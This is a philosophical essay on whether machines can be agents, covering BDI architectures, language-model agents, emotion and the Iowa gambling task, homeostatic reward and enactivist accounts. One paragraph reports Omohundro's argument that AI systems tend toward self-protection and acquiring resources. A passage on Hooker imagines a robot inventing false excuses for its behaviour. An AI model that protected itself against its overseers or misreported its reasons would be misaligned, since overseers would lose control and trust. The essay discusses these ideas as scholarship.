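The philosopher Michael Bratman gave intentions a role of their own in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987). He saw humans as planning agents, who need plans to coordinate their activities over time and with other people. Suppose Maya decides on Monday to take Friday's train to visit her sister. Her intention gives her problems to solve, such as buying a ticket and finding someone to feed the cat. It rules out incompatible options, so she turns down a dinner on Friday. It also leads her to check whether her efforts are working,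 so she tries again if the booking site crashes.

People also tend not to reconsider an intention once they have formed it. When a friend mentions a concert on Friday, Maya doesn't reconsider her trip, although she might have chosen the concert if she had heard of it first. Deliberation takes time, and she and her sister have already made other arrangements that depend on the visit. But if her sister falls ill, Maya should think again. Planning well depends partly on knowing when new information is a good reason to reconsider.

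Some philosophers think this account leaves out what is most important about intending. In *Action, Reason and Will*, Ally (2025) objects to explaining intention by plans and coordination, and describes intention as a commitment of the will to bring about something the person sees as good. An engineer would find such a commitment hard to program. The roles Bratman gives to intentions are much closer to a specification, and he helped to write one based on them.

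### The belief-desire-intention architecture

In 1988, Bratman, David Israel and Martha Pollack described an architecture for agents with limited time to think. One component works out how to achieve the agent's existing goals, and another looks for new opportunities. A filter then removes options that conflict with what the agent already intends, so the agent deliberates only about the rest. An override lets a conflicting option through if it is important enough, as it would be if Maya got news of an illness.

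Cohen and Levesque, in *Intention is choice with commitment* (1990), stated in logic when an agent may drop a goal. They called a goal of this kind a persistent goal. An agent has a persistent goal that φ when it satisfies

Choose(later φ) ∧ Believe(not φ) ∧ Before[Believe(φ) ∨ Believe(never φ), not Choose(later φ)]

The first part means that the agent has chosen a future in which φ comes true, and the second that it believes φ is not true yet. The third part is the commitment. Before[p, q] means that if q ever comes true, p comes true first. So if the agent ever stops choosing φ, it must first have come to believe either that φ is true or that φ never will be. The rule depends on the agent's beliefs, so a delivery robot may drop its goal if it wrongly believes that the parcel has arrived.

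An agent that could drop a goal only in these two cases would be fanatical, because it would keep trying to deliver a parcel after the customer had cancelled the order. Cohen and Levesque therefore also let a goal depend on a reason, and the agent may drop the goal if it stops believing the reason holds.

Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff developed another logic of beliefs, desires and intentions, and in 1995 they set out the program loop that many later systems followed. This design became known as the belief-desire-intention (BDI) architecture. *Agentic AI and Multiagentic* (2025) points out that the beliefs, desires and intentions in such a system are explicit data structures, so an engineer can open the program and read them.

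A robot might have to take a parcel to an office by 5:00 and also intend to be at its charger by 3:00. At 2:30 it reaches the office and finds the door locked. Systems differ in the order of the steps, but a typical cycle would run as follows.

1. The robot updates its beliefs. The handle doesn't turn, so it replaces "the door is open" with "the door is locked".
2. It checks its intentions. It has not delivered the parcel and does not believe that delivery is impossible, so it keeps that goal. It drops its plan to go in through this door.
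3. It generates options from a library of plans. For a locked room, the library suggests waiting for the occupant, calling the caretaker or trying the side entrance.
4. It filters the options. The occupant's calendar shows a meeting until 3:30, and waiting that long would conflict with charging at 3:00.
5. It deliberates about the two options left. The caretaker needs twenty minutes and the side entrance is two minutes away, so it chooses the side entrance.
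6. It adopts this plan as an intention, carries out the first step, and begins the cycle again.

Rao and Georgeff distinguished three levels of commitment, which determine when an agent gives up an intention. A blindly committed agent keeps an intention until it believes it has succeeded. A single-minded agent also gives up if it believes success is impossible, and an open-minded agent gives up if it no longer has the goal.

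| What the robot comes to believe | Blind | Single-minded | Open-minded |
|---|---|---|---|
| The occupant has the parcel | Stops | Stops | Stops |
| Nobody will ever be able to deliver it | Continues | Stops | Stops |
| The customer has cancelled, so the robot no longer has the goal | Continues | Continues | Stops |

### What the programme achieved and where it broke

Georgeff and his colleagues applied an early BDI system to diagnosing faults on the space shuttle, and another system handled simulated and live air traffic data in trials at Sydney airport. In 1991, David Kinny and Georgeff tested Bratman's idea that it is useful to resist reconsidering one's plans. They ran agents in a simulated grid where opportunities appeared and disappeared. Agents that rarely reconsidered did better than those that reconsidered often when the grid changed slowly, but worse when it changed fast.

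The architecture's weakness was that people had to write its plans. If nobody had thought of a locked door, the robot would have had no plan for one and could not have learned one from experience. The logic also described agents that no computer could fully implement, because they believed every logical consequence of their beliefs. Rao and Georgeff's practical system used simple lists of facts instead. Many researchers have since tried to add learning, and *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (2025) surveys their work.

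Critics may also doubt that these structures deserve their names. In 1976, the computer scientist Drew McDermott warned his colleagues that calling part of a program "understand" does not make it understand anything. The same goes for a list called "intentions". A functionalist would reply that the list's effects matter more than its name. The list gives the robot problems to solve, rules out conflicting options and keeps the robot trying, which are the effects Bratman described. But the robot's intentions do much less than Maya's, and engineers chose all the robot's goals.

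The BDI programme gives the knowledge claim only limited support. Its builders needed to understand the role of intentions in planning before they could build these systems, but they did not need to know how the brain carries out planning. Bratman's theory came largely from reflection on everyday planning, so builders did not have to wait for neuroscience.

### What reappears in language-model agents

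Language-model agents have brought many of these ideas back. In *From the logic of coordination to goal-directed reasoning*, Haidemariam (2026) compares the explicit intentions of earlier agents with the task lists that current systems update as they work, and describes these lists as approximations of intentional structures. The text in the model's context serves some of the functions of beliefs, and the user's request supplies a goal.

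The biggest change is that nobody has to write a plan for every situation. A language model can suggest what to do about a locked door even if no programmer thought of it. Some designs combine language models with hand-written plans. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) describes NatBDI, in which developers write plans in restricted English and a language-processing model checks whether the agent's beliefs meet a plan's conditions. Such a system could match "the handle won't turn" to a plan for locked rooms, although the two share no words.

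Newer agents often lack the commitment rule. When the software agent gave up its database change and kept looking for the fault, it dropped a means and kept the end, as Cohen and Levesque's rule requires. But unless its builders added such a rule, nothing in the surrounding program made it do this, and it might equally have given up early or continued after the customer cancelled. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (2025) recommends restoring the rule by letting a language model propose beliefs and draft plans while ordinary code decides when a plan becomes a commitment and after which events the agent should reconsider it.

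Commitment can also be measured from outside. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) counts an agent as committed to a goal if a measure of its intention stays high unless the agent believes the goal is achieved or no longer feasible. The measure relies on the agent's behaviour and a model of its situation, so it doesn't require finding an intention inside the system. It could show that a learned system behaves as if it had an intention, but deviant causal chains are a reason to also ask what produces the behaviour.

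### Frankfurt's and Velleman's demands

Some philosophers think that explaining human agency through beliefs, desires and plans leaves out something essential. Harry Frankfurt argued in 1971 that persons differ from other agents in caring about their own motives. An addict, for example, may want a drug and also want not to be moved by that desire. In Frankfurt's terms, people identify with a desire when they want it to move them, and this makes the desire more fully theirs.

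A programmer could easily write a program that ranks its own goals and weakens the ones it ranks low. Frankfurt's defenders would say that the program doesn't care about the ranking. But Gary Watson objected that even in humans, a desire about a desire is still only a desire, so it is unclear why it should represent the person any more than the original one does. Frankfurt was explaining what distinguishes persons, and he accepted that other animals act, so a machine that failed his test for personhood might still be an agent.

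David Velleman's challenge goes further. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that he took Frankfurt's point to reveal a flaw in the standard theory: if a person can disown any of the beliefs and desires that cause an action, those states do not add up to the person taking part in it. Velleman therefore looked for a motive that the agent cannot disown and that can play the agent's role, and he proposed the desire to act in accordance with reasons.

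Alfred Mele replied that a desire cannot be the agent, because desires do not deliberate or decide. He also thinks that someone moved by a disowned desire still takes part in the action, but in a defective way. That seems right of the addict, who still looks for the drug, pays for it and takes it. If so, Velleman has described an especially good kind of human action but has not shown that the standard theory leaves out the agent.

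An agent that fits Velleman's own account could also be built. Swanepoel and Corks (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Agency*, report his advice to a Frankenstein who wants his monster to be an agent. The monster should tend towards knowing what it is doing, and should do only what it has made up its mind to do. A language-model agent that writes down its next step and then takes it outwardly fits this description. Experiments on inner goals are needed to tell whether the written step guides the behaviour or merely accompanies it. Ally rejects Velleman's account even for humans, because acting in line with a representation of one's strongest motives does not seem to be genuine self-determination.

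### Ties and willed reasons

Swanepoel and Corks give a different reason to doubt that machines are agents, based on the work of the philosopher Ruth Chang. Chang imagines someone choosing between becoming a philosopher and becoming a trapeze artist, who has examined all the reasons and found that they favour neither career. Tossing a coin seems wrong for such an important choice, and examining the reasons again may not help. Chang thinks the person can instead will something to be a reason. They might commit themselves to their secret love of sequins, which then becomes a reason to choose the trapeze. By making such commitments, people partly decide who they are.

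Swanepoel and Corks argue that this ability is a hallmark of agency and that machines lack it. They examine groups of neural networks that vote on a classification, such as whether a photograph shows a dog or a cat. When the votes tie, designers have several ways to choose a winner, none of which involves willing a reason. The system can pick the animal that was more common in its training data, or the one its networks were more confident about. It can also compare the photograph with the most similar known images. If all else fails, it can pick the network with the lowest number, or choose at random.

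But these classifiers are a poor test of Chang's theory. A photograph of a dog shows a dog whatever anyone commits to, so the will has nothing to settle. Likewise, a doctor who cannot tell whether a tumour is cancerous shouldn't will a reason to call it harmless. Chang's cases also differ from ties. She thinks two careers can be "on a par", meaning neither is better but they are not exactly equal. A small pay rise for philosophers would not settle the choice, whereas one extra vote settles a tie between networks.

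In Swanepoel and Corks's example about action, a manager must choose between two equally good job candidates. The manager wills one candidate's membership of a debating club to be a reason to hire that person, and does so. This is a strange model of good agency, since the other candidate could fairly complain, and a lottery might have been more just. Other philosophers they discuss think such choices go beyond reasoning altogether, so it is disputed whether willing a reason is part of rational choice.

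A programmer could also imitate the process. When two options tie, a machine could choose a feature of one, give it extra weight, and keep that weight in later decisions. After choosing the trapeze for its sequins, it would favour sequins next time too. Swanepoel and Corks quote with approval the view that a being without an "I" does not really want anything, so they would probably answer that the machine has no self to commit. That may be true, but then the argument depends on the missing self, and the ties add little to it. They also offer no experimental evidence that people in Chang's situation create a reason and then act on it, and some people may choose arbitrarily and find the reason afterwards.

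### Responding to reasons without emotion

Hooker (2018), in *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, requires much less of an agent. Behaviour is an action, on this account, if we can reasonably explain it both by its physical causes and by the agent's reasons for it. We can explain a mosquito's bite only by its physical causes. Hooker imagines a housework robot that leaves the dishes unwashed. When asked why, it says that its joints are starting to rust and that its mechanic advised it to avoid water until it has a protective coating. Hooker counts the robot as an agent if its owner can regularly explain its behaviour by such reasons, even if the owner could also predict everything it does from its program. The robot does not need emotions or feelings to be an agent.

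Ally would disagree, at least about humans, because he thinks judging something worth doing partly consists in feeling its value. But how humans make such judgements does not show how every agent must make them. Hooker's robot treats rust as something to avoid and changes its behaviour accordingly, which is a large part of what a judgement of value does.

Davidson's argument is a more serious problem for Hooker. The robot might skip the dishes because of a programming error and then make up a plausible story about rust. Its owner could have many sensible conversations with it before finding out. Hooker doesn't require the stated reason to cause the behaviour, so a robot that was good at inventing excuses would count as an agent. Adding this requirement would improve the account, and the robot would still not need emotions.

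### Starting an action and reasoning about it

None of these accounts of reasons explains who or what starts an action. Sekatskaya (2026), in *Against Coercion*, suggests that language models separate initiative from reasoning, which occur together in animals. Every animal that can plan can also start actions by itself, because its ancestors had to find food and escape predators long before any could think complex thoughts. A language model, which learned from human text instead, can analyse a problem in depth and yet do nothing until someone prompts it. Sekatskaya concludes that the link between initiative and reasoning is an accident of evolution. The brain-damaged monkeys that moved less on their own but still responded to cues are a partial parallel, although responding to a cue is far simpler than reasoning.

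Sekatskaya's argument has a gap, however. She credits language models with some weak reasons-responsiveness, a standard she takes from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. To meet it, a system must be able to recognise a sufficient reason to do otherwise in at least some alternative situation, and then act on it. A model that only produces text meets this standard only if producing text counts as acting. If it does, the model acts whenever it answers, but it cannot begin unprompted. Otherwise, the model may reason well but has not shown that it can act for reasons.

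Engineers can make a model start work without a user, and Sekatskaya expects future systems to have full initiative. The simplest method is a timer that runs the model every hour, but a timer can also start a central heating system, which nobody thinks has initiative. It would be more impressive if a software agent noticed during a routine check that a disk was filling up, and began a repair because it expected another failure. On the standard theory, an agent initiates an action when its intentions cause the action in the right way, so it would not matter that an hourly timer had started the check. Some philosophers reject this theory and hold that agents have a basic power to start actions, which does not reduce to the effects of their intentions and reasons. They would not accept the disk repair as proof of initiative, but they would have to explain how anyone could tell that a human has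 this power.

Initiative also includes holding back. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) counts waiting and deliberately not acting as part of an agent's behaviour. An agent is waiting in this sense if it sees the disk filling up but has a reason to leave it alone until the overnight backup finishes. A model that nobody has prompted is not waiting, because it has no reason for its silence.

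## Whether agency needs emotion, bodily needs or a living body

Sekatskaya traced initiative in animals to their need to find food and escape predators. A software agent has no such needs, and nothing seems to be at stake for it when a payment fails. Some critics think this disqualifies machines as agents. The least demanding of them say an agent needs emotions to direct its thinking. Others say its goals must come from the needs of a body, or that it must be alive.

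In a lecture discussed in Conscious Entities' *meh bots* (2018), the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden argued that robots will not take over because they don't care what happens, and that no computer has motives as human beings do. The blogger agrees that existing computers lack motives but finds no convincing explanation in the lecture of why computers could never have them. Researchers in several fields have tried to explain why they couldn't.

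### Emotion as an interrupt

In 1963, the psychologist Ulric Neisser objected to the idea that machines would think as people do. He wrote that human thinking begins in close association with emotion and serves many motives at once, while the programs of the time had neither feature. Herbert Simon, who had helped write some of those programs, replied in *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition* (1967). He accepted these differences but argued that an information-processing system could have both features.

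Simon assumed that the brain can do only a few things at a time. Such a system can still serve many goals if it takes them in turn and has rules for when to leave each one. Simon listed four such rules: the system can stop when it has succeeded, when the result is good enough, when time runs out, or when it has tried a set of methods and all have failed. But some matters cannot wait. An animal looking for water, for example, must respond to a predator immediately to survive.

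Simon therefore added an interrupt system. Part of the system must watch almost continuously for urgent conditions and be able to interrupt the main work. The trigger may be an outside event such as a loud noise, a bodily need that has passed a threshold, or a memory that arouses anxiety. Simon identified this mechanism with emotion because sudden and intense stimuli also arouse the body and lead people to report feelings. He largely set the feelings themselves aside and conceded that his theory probably did not explain why music moves people.

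The theory does explain why emotion fades with practice. A novice cyclist keeps breaking off a conversation to look at the road, but an experienced one can talk and balance at the same time, so the conversation is interrupted less often. The theory also explains how emotion can be both useful and harmful. A trained soldier who hears an aircraft drops everything and begins an elaborate routine. If the noise keeps interrupting that routine too, the soldier may do nothing effective.

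The software agent that repaired the payment service would benefit from such a mechanism. If the service began charging customers twice while the agent was reading the logs, and the surrounding program delivered no new messages until the current task ended, the agent would not find out in time. Its builders could add a monitor that stops the model and puts the alarm into its context. That would meet both of Simon's requirements, and operating systems have long interrupted programs in a similar way. If emotion is only an interrupt mechanism of this kind, agents in an unpredictable world do need it, and engineers can build it without studying fear.

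Sloman and Croucher (1981), in *Why robots will have emotions*, explained emotions as the result of interactions between motives, beliefs and perceptions, as when the real or imagined violation of one motive disturbs processes that serve another. Sloman (2004), in *What Are Emotion Theories About?*, complained that many readers had misunderstood them as saying that intelligence requires emotion. They had argued that a robot with limited resources in a fast-changing environment needs quick, crude alarm mechanisms, and that any robot with such alarms could get into emotional states. Intelligence would not require those states, just as driving requires brakes, which make skids possible, but does not require skidding.

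Sloman thinks whether intelligence requires emotion depends on what "emotion" means. If it covers every goal and preference, intelligent action obviously requires emotion, because an agent without preferences has no basis for choosing. If it refers to one part of a mind disrupting another, intelligence does not require emotion, which often gets in the way of sensible decisions. In an online post, *Emotions* (1990), he also distinguished having emotions from feeling them, and thought that feeling them would take extra mechanisms for self-monitoring. He thought nausea and being startled would require a body like ours or a simulation of one, but that a nearly bodiless mind with the right architecture could be disappointed when a mathematical idea failed.

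Designers may not have to work out the emotional response themselves. Pacella, Ponticorvo and colleagues (2017), in *Basic emotions and adaptation*, bred simulated robots that had to keep or discard objects in safe or dangerous environments. All the objects looked the same, and a wrong choice brought an electric shock that shortened the robot's life. Over the generations, the robots evolved to gather information about their environment and then switch to an inherited pattern of behaviour that suited it. The researchers describe this as fear, in a sense that requires no experience. The result gives the convergence claim a little support because nobody wrote the strategy. However, the researchers had given the robots inputs that registered the results of their past actions, and the robots performed best only with a built-in sense of time.

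### Somatic markers and the Iowa gambling task

The software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor argued that machines would fail to pass for human in conversation partly because they lack emotion, but the most influential evidence that decisions need emotion comes from neurology. The neurologist Antonio Damasio proposed the somatic marker hypothesis to explain puzzling observations of patients with frontal lobe damage. The hypothesis holds that bodily responses help people choose. When a person considers an option, the brain draws on the bodily states that accompanied similar outcomes in the past, and these mark the option as good or bad.

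One of these patients, E.V.R., had damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the front of the brain near the midline. His memory and intellect were intact, and he could solve social problems and moral dilemmas when somebody described them to him. Yet in his own life he repeatedly made decisions that went against his interests and did not learn from the results. To reproduce this difficulty in the laboratory, Bechara, Damasio and colleagues invented the Iowa gambling task, which they described in *Insensitivity to future consequences following damage to human prefrontal cortex* (1994).

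Participants received a $2,000 loan of play money and chose cards one at a time from four decks. Every card paid something, and some also carried a penalty. The participants knew they should make as much money as possible, but not how the decks differed or that the game would end after 100 cards. *Reanalyzing the Maia and McClelland (2004) Empirical Data* (Chiu, Huang and colleagues, 2022) lists the penalties card by card. The first ten cards of each deck gave the following results.

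| Deck | Payment per card | Penalties | Total paid | Total penalties | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | Five, from $150 to $350 | $1,000 | $1,250 | −$250 |
| B | $100 | One of $1,250 | $1,000 | $1,250 | −$250 |
| C | $50 | Five of $50 | $500 | $250 | +$250 |
| D | $50 | One of $250 | $500 | $250 | +$250 |

Bechara and colleagues compared E.V.R. and six similar patients with 44 healthy people and nine people with damage elsewhere in the brain. The healthy participants tried all the decks, favoured A and B at first, and then moved towards C and D. The nine people with other brain damage did as well as the healthy participants. E.V.R. and the six similar patients kept returning to A and B. After a large loss they avoided the deck that had caused it, as healthy people do, but they soon went back. E.V.R. did no better when he repeated the task a month later, the day after that,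 and after six months.

In a version of the task with immediate penalties and delayed rewards, the penalties influenced the patients more than the rewards did, so the patients were not simply greedy or indifferent to punishment. Bechara and colleagues concluded that they were unresponsive to future consequences, good or bad. The patients might be unable to keep an imagined future in mind long enough, or they might imagine it well but attach no positive or negative value to it. The second explanation fits the somatic marker hypothesis better, and the researchers' preliminary results supported it, although the researchers did not rule out a combination of the two.

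In 1997, the same group also measured skin conductance, which rises when a person sweats slightly. Healthy people's skin responded as they chose cards, while the patients' responses stayed low. The researchers reported that healthy people began avoiding the bad decks before they could explain what was wrong with them, and concluded that nonconscious biases had guided the choices.

Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, suspected that the participants had known more than they reported when asked the original open-ended questions. They tested two groups of 20 healthy people. The first group answered the original questions, and the second rated each deck, explained their ratings and estimated what the decks would pay. The second group showed relevant knowledge much earlier, and their choices were consistent with it. The type of question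 did not significantly affect how well people played. On average, the first group took 58.6 of their 100 cards from the good decks, and the second took 63.55. If people already know which decks are good, an unconscious bodily signal isn't needed to explain their choices.

Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (2005) replied in *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis* that Maia and McClelland had tested no patients and had not measured skin conductance. They also argued that people often know what is best and do something else, so emotion may still connect knowledge to behaviour. Maia and McClelland answered that they had set out only to show that the task has a simpler explanation, not to prove the hypothesis false. *Emotion, rationality, and decision-making* points out that some critics assume somatic markers must be unconscious or must replace reasoning, though Damasio claims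 neither.

Chiu and colleagues reanalyzed Maia and McClelland's data and found that healthy people chose deck B far more often than deck A, although the two are equally bad in the long run. On average, they took 27 cards from B and 14.4 from A with the original questions, and about 22 and 14.5 with the new ones. They seem to have liked that deck B pays out without a penalty nine times in ten. This is a problem for both explanations, because healthy people may be less far-sighted in this game than either implies.

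Researchers also disagree about what the patients' difficulty is. Stocco and Fum (2007) list work by Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah among the challenges. When Fellows and Farah rearranged the cards so that the bad decks no longer looked attractive at the start, their patients did about as well as healthy people. This suggests that the patients may have trouble abandoning a preference they have already formed, rather than a general blindness to the future.

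### Emotion or fast valuation?

Even if Damasio is right about the patients, it does not follow that every agent needs emotion. Sloman argues that the impairment of both emotion and intelligence by frontal damage does not show that intelligence requires emotion, because both could depend on a common mechanism without depending on each other. Damage to a part also shows only what that particular system needs, just as stopping a petrol car by cutting its fuel line does not show that electric cars need one.

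A program without emotions can do the gambling task easily by recording the average result from each deck. After ten cards from each, the averages are −$25 per card for A and B, and +$25 for C and D. But when Bechara and colleagues asked healthy participants with superior memory and intelligence to keep track of the penalties, even they could not calculate the net result for each deck. A feeling about a deck may therefore be a good substitute for arithmetic that people cannot do in their heads.

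Damasio's defenders could reply that real decisions are unlike choosing among four decks of cards. Nobody can calculate the value of a friendship or a career, so an agent needs a quick way to mark some options as worth considering and dismiss the rest. This is a good argument for fast valuation, but programmers do not need a theory of emotion to make a chess program assign rough values to positions it has no time to analyse fully.

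It is even less certain that agency requires bodily feedback. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* reports strong evidence against an important role for bodily responses in producing emotions, and describes Damasio's theory as a weakened form of a nineteenth-century view. In Damasio's example, a squirrel sees a cat, is jolted by the state of its body, and runs. But the squirrel's brain must already have treated the cat as dangerous to produce the jolt, so it is unclear what the bodily response adds. *Unconscious knowledge* explains that the hypothesis also allows for an "as-if body loop", in which the brain uses a stored association with a bodily state without producing that state again. This often happens in practice. A machine could have something similar, though a defender of the hypothesis would say that the association must first have come from a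 real body.

### Goals that come from a body's needs

A machine that values options quickly still needs a source for its values. In *Genes, affect, and reason* (2016), Moss describes the common view that robots need something like affect to filter their experience by their goals and interests, because they would otherwise have too many possibilities to consider. But Moss argues that engineers cannot simply add human-like affect to a robot, because in organisms affect is part of an evolved biological system. On this view, the living body that gives markers their purpose matters more than the markers the patients lacked.

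In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019), Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio proposed building robots with something like homeostasis, the process by which an organism keeps conditions such as its temperature and blood sugar within the range it needs to survive. They suggested giving robots soft, vulnerable bodies full of sensors, so that a robot could detect strain and damage and would have to act to preserve itself. Events would then matter to the robot because they could harm or help its body. Man and Damasio hoped that such a machine would have an equivalent of feeling, and that this would make it more adaptable. They did not report a working robot with feelings.

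Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin had already expressed the idea of need-based goals in mathematics. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system learns to choose actions that bring reward, and a programmer usually decides what counts as reward. In *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (2014), Keramati and Gutkin calculated the reward from the state of the body instead. Each internal condition has a set point, which is its ideal level. With two conditions, h₁ and h₂, and set points h₁* and h₂*, a simple version of their measure of need is

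D = √[(h₁* − h₁)² + (h₂* − h₂)²]

This is the ordinary straight-line distance between the body's present state and its ideal state. Keramati and Gutkin allow other exponents, which change how steeply need grows. The reward for an action is the amount by which it reduces the distance:

reward = D before the action − D after the action

Suppose an animal is 3 units short of food and 4 units short of water. Its distance from the ideal state is √(3² + 4²) = 5. Each meal supplies 3 units of food and each drink supplies 3 units of water. For simplicity, the animal uses up neither in between.

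| Shortfall before (food, water) | Action | Shortfall after | Distance before and after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 4 | Eat | 0, 4 | 5 and 4 | 1.00 |
| 3, 4 | Drink | 3, 1 | 5 and 3.16 | 1.84 |
| 3, 1 | Eat | 0, 1 | 3.16 and 1 | 2.16 |
| 0, 1 | Eat | 3 too much, 1 | 1 and 3.16 | −2.16 |

The same meal is worth 1.00 to the animal when it is thirsty and 2.16 once it has drunk. Eating again when full is punishing. The animal's condition determines when food is good, so no one has to tell it. Thirst lowers the value of food, which Keramati and Gutkin connect to experiments in which one need suppressed behaviour directed at another.

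The animal ends in the same state whether it eats or drinks first, and in both cases its rewards add up to 4. The order matters if the animal prefers to have rewards sooner. Let γ be a number between 0 and 1, and let each step of delay multiply a reward's value by γ. If D₀ is the distance at the start and D₁, D₂ and so on are the later distances, then

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

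D₀ is fixed, so the left side can grow only if the later distances shrink, and the earliest of these count most. An agent that maximises its discounted reward therefore keeps its body as close as possible to the set points. With γ at 0.9, drinking first is worth 1.84 + 0.9 × 2.16, or about 3.78, while eating first is worth 1 + 0.9 × 3, or 3.70, so the animal should deal with its worse need, thirst, first.

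A functionalist can accept all this and point out that the formula works for any two numbers. A programmer could label two numbers "food" and "water" in a program that doesn't eat or drink, and the program would learn to keep them near their set points. So either this program has needs, which few people would accept, or a need is more than a number that a system learns to keep steady.

Yin and Wu (2026), in *Generative models of living development*, distinguish reward from concern. They say a variable counts as a concern only if it helps to keep the system working, constrains what the system does across several domains, leaves the system vulnerable when something disturbs it, and can change through the system's own history. Calling a variable "energy" or "pain" is not enough. The program's "food" number fails the first criterion, because the program runs equally well at any value. A robot's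 battery charge could meet the criteria if the robot also learned from experience how to protect it. A software agent could perhaps meet them if it had to earn the money that paid for its computing. Yin and Wu stress that their criteria establish only a functional concern, and that whether the system experiences anything is a separate question.

This means bodily need could be added to a machine, so it is not a barrier to building an artificial agent. It is also doubtful that all an agent's goals must come from its body. Yin and Wu give the example of someone who accepts hunger to keep a promise. Perhaps nobody would make promises without first having been a hungry and dependent child, but that explains how people come to have such goals, not what it is to have them.

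*Moral zombies* (Véliz, 2021) discusses the computer scientist Steve Omohundro's argument that an artificial system with almost any goal will tend to protect itself and acquire resources, because it can achieve more that way. Its tendency to survive would then arise from having a goal, whereas animals have goals because they need to survive. Véliz denies that this tendency is a drive in the human sense, since the machine feels no pull towards anything. But if Omohundro's argument is sound, a machine does not need homeostasis to act in ways that protect itself.

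### Being alive and having norms of one's own

Xabier Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde take the argument to its most demanding stage. In *Defining Agency* (2009), they wrote within the enactive tradition, which explains minds by the activity through which living things maintain themselves. They set three conditions:

- Individuality: the system's own processes distinguish it from its surroundings, so an observer does not have to decide where it begins and ends.
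- Asymmetry: the system is the source of changes in its relation to the environment, and is not just pushed about by it.
- Normativity: the system regulates that relation according to norms of its own, so that its actions can succeed or fail for the system itself.

A bacterium that swims towards sugar meets all three conditions. Its chemistry produces the membrane that separates it from the water, it changes its own direction, and it will die if it keeps swimming the wrong way. A thermostat switches the heating on and off, but its owner chose the temperature, and a cold house does the thermostat no harm. Yin and Wu make a similar point about artificial systems, which usually succeed or fail by the standards of a task set by somebody else.

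The neuroscientist Kevin Mitchell, in *Free Agents* (2023), adds an evolutionary history of agency. The earliest living things had to work to stay alive, so unlike rocks, they had a stake in what happened next. Information about their surroundings became meaningful because it bore on their survival. Nervous systems later allowed animals to store such meanings, compare possible actions, and act for reasons that natural selection and their own learning had built into them. Mitchell therefore holds that the whole animal, and not merely its parts, causes its actions. He suggests that people building artificial agents might do better to follow a similar path than to start with pure intelligence.

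A functionalist can reply that the enactive account's conditions describe an organisation, which a machine could have. A robot that repaired itself, found its own power and learned what damages it would come close to having it. Barandiaran and his colleagues do not define agency by cells or carbon, so they could accept a machine as an agent. They would deny that today's software agents qualify, since people maintain their computers and choose their tasks.

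But human action is a problem for the condition about norms. A soldier who falls on a grenade to save others acts intentionally and destroys the system that the norms are supposed to sustain. Yin and Wu deal with such cases by distinguishing levels of agency. On the model they use, social and symbolic norms can conflict with biological advantage, but the higher levels depend on the lower ones. If a norm about promises can guide an action that makes its agent worse off, a functionalist will ask why something could not follow such norms without first having biological ones. To answer, the enactivist has to show that such norms depend on biological ones by their nature, and not just because of how animals acquired them.

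Mitchell's history raises a similar difficulty. It explains how agents came to exist, and perhaps shows that the first ones had to be alive, but evolution may not be the only way to produce agents. Training a language model also selects some structures over others, though for predicting text rather than for survival. Mitchell can reply that this kind of selection gives the model no stake in anything. A functionalist will then ask what a stake adds to the ability to pursue an aim, revise it and give it up for good reason.

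### Whether relevance can be computed

Johannes Jaeger, Anna Riedl and colleagues, in *Naturalizing relevance realization* (2024), argue that no algorithm could be an agent. An organism lives in a world with endlessly many features and must pick out the few that matter. An algorithm works only once somebody has defined the problem, including which features it may consider. A second algorithm could define problems for the first, but someone would have to decide what the second may consider, and so on without end. According to Jaeger and colleagues, organisms escape this regress because they must keep remaking themselves to survive, which makes things matter to them before they calculate anything.

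In the payment example, the database, the network, the weather or the name of the company could in principle have caused the failures. An engineer ignores almost all such possibilities without thinking, and would find it hard to write down a rule for doing so.

Even so, the regress must end in organisms too, with something the organism did not choose. A bacterium responds to sugar because its ancestors that did so survived. If natural selection can produce a sense of relevance that nobody worked out in advance, training might too. A language-model agent usually checks the logs rather than the weather, although nobody gave it a list of relevant features.

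Jaeger and colleagues could answer that the model borrowed its sense of relevance from the people who wrote its training text. But that concerns where the ability came from, and people also learn much of what matters from others. They could also predict that the model will fail when a situation calls for a kind of relevance that no one has written about. Experiments could test this prediction, which is a version of the capability claim. Finally, they could reply that a computer only simulates a grasp of relevance, much as John Searle held that a program can simulate understanding without having any, but that argument no longer depends on the regress.

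These biological accounts support the prerequisite thesis less than they seem to. If a bacterium is an agent, then agency does not require human-like mechanisms of volition, because a bacterium has no intentions, no readiness potential and no prefrontal cortex. If agency depends on life, the builders of artificial agents have to understand or reproduce self-maintenance, but they do not have to understand human volition.

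### Véliz on feeling the pull of a reason

Véliz imagines "moral zombies", who behave exactly like moral agents but feel nothing. Suppose you ask a zombie to stop stepping on your foot because it hurts, and the zombie moves. Véliz doubts that it has responded to your reason, because it has never felt pain. Similarly, a robot that offers to carry someone's heavy groceries has followed an instruction. It has no desire to relieve the person's aching arms and no idea what the ache feels like. For Véliz, a reason is something that matters to an agent, and an agent can change course in response to reasons only if it can "feel the pull of reason".

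She takes from Hume the idea that beliefs alone do not move anyone to act morally, and that people also need feelings. Someone who considers an action imagines the pain or pleasure it might cause, and this memory of feeling moves them. The values of a system that feels nothing would be items on a list, perhaps with numbers as weights. On this view, Hooker's housework robot, which avoids water because its joints are rusting, would have a rule about water but no reason to avoid it.

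Véliz's conclusion is about moral agency, which involves being responsible for what one does. She describes an agent in general much more loosely, as an entity that can be the source of action. Psychopaths often have normal or high intelligence but lack guilt and sympathy, and Véliz uses them to show that intelligence does not guarantee moral agency. Yet psychopaths plan, deceive and carry out their intentions, so they are agents in this looser sense. They feel pleasure and pain, so they are not zombies, but they show that agency can exist without the moral emotions.

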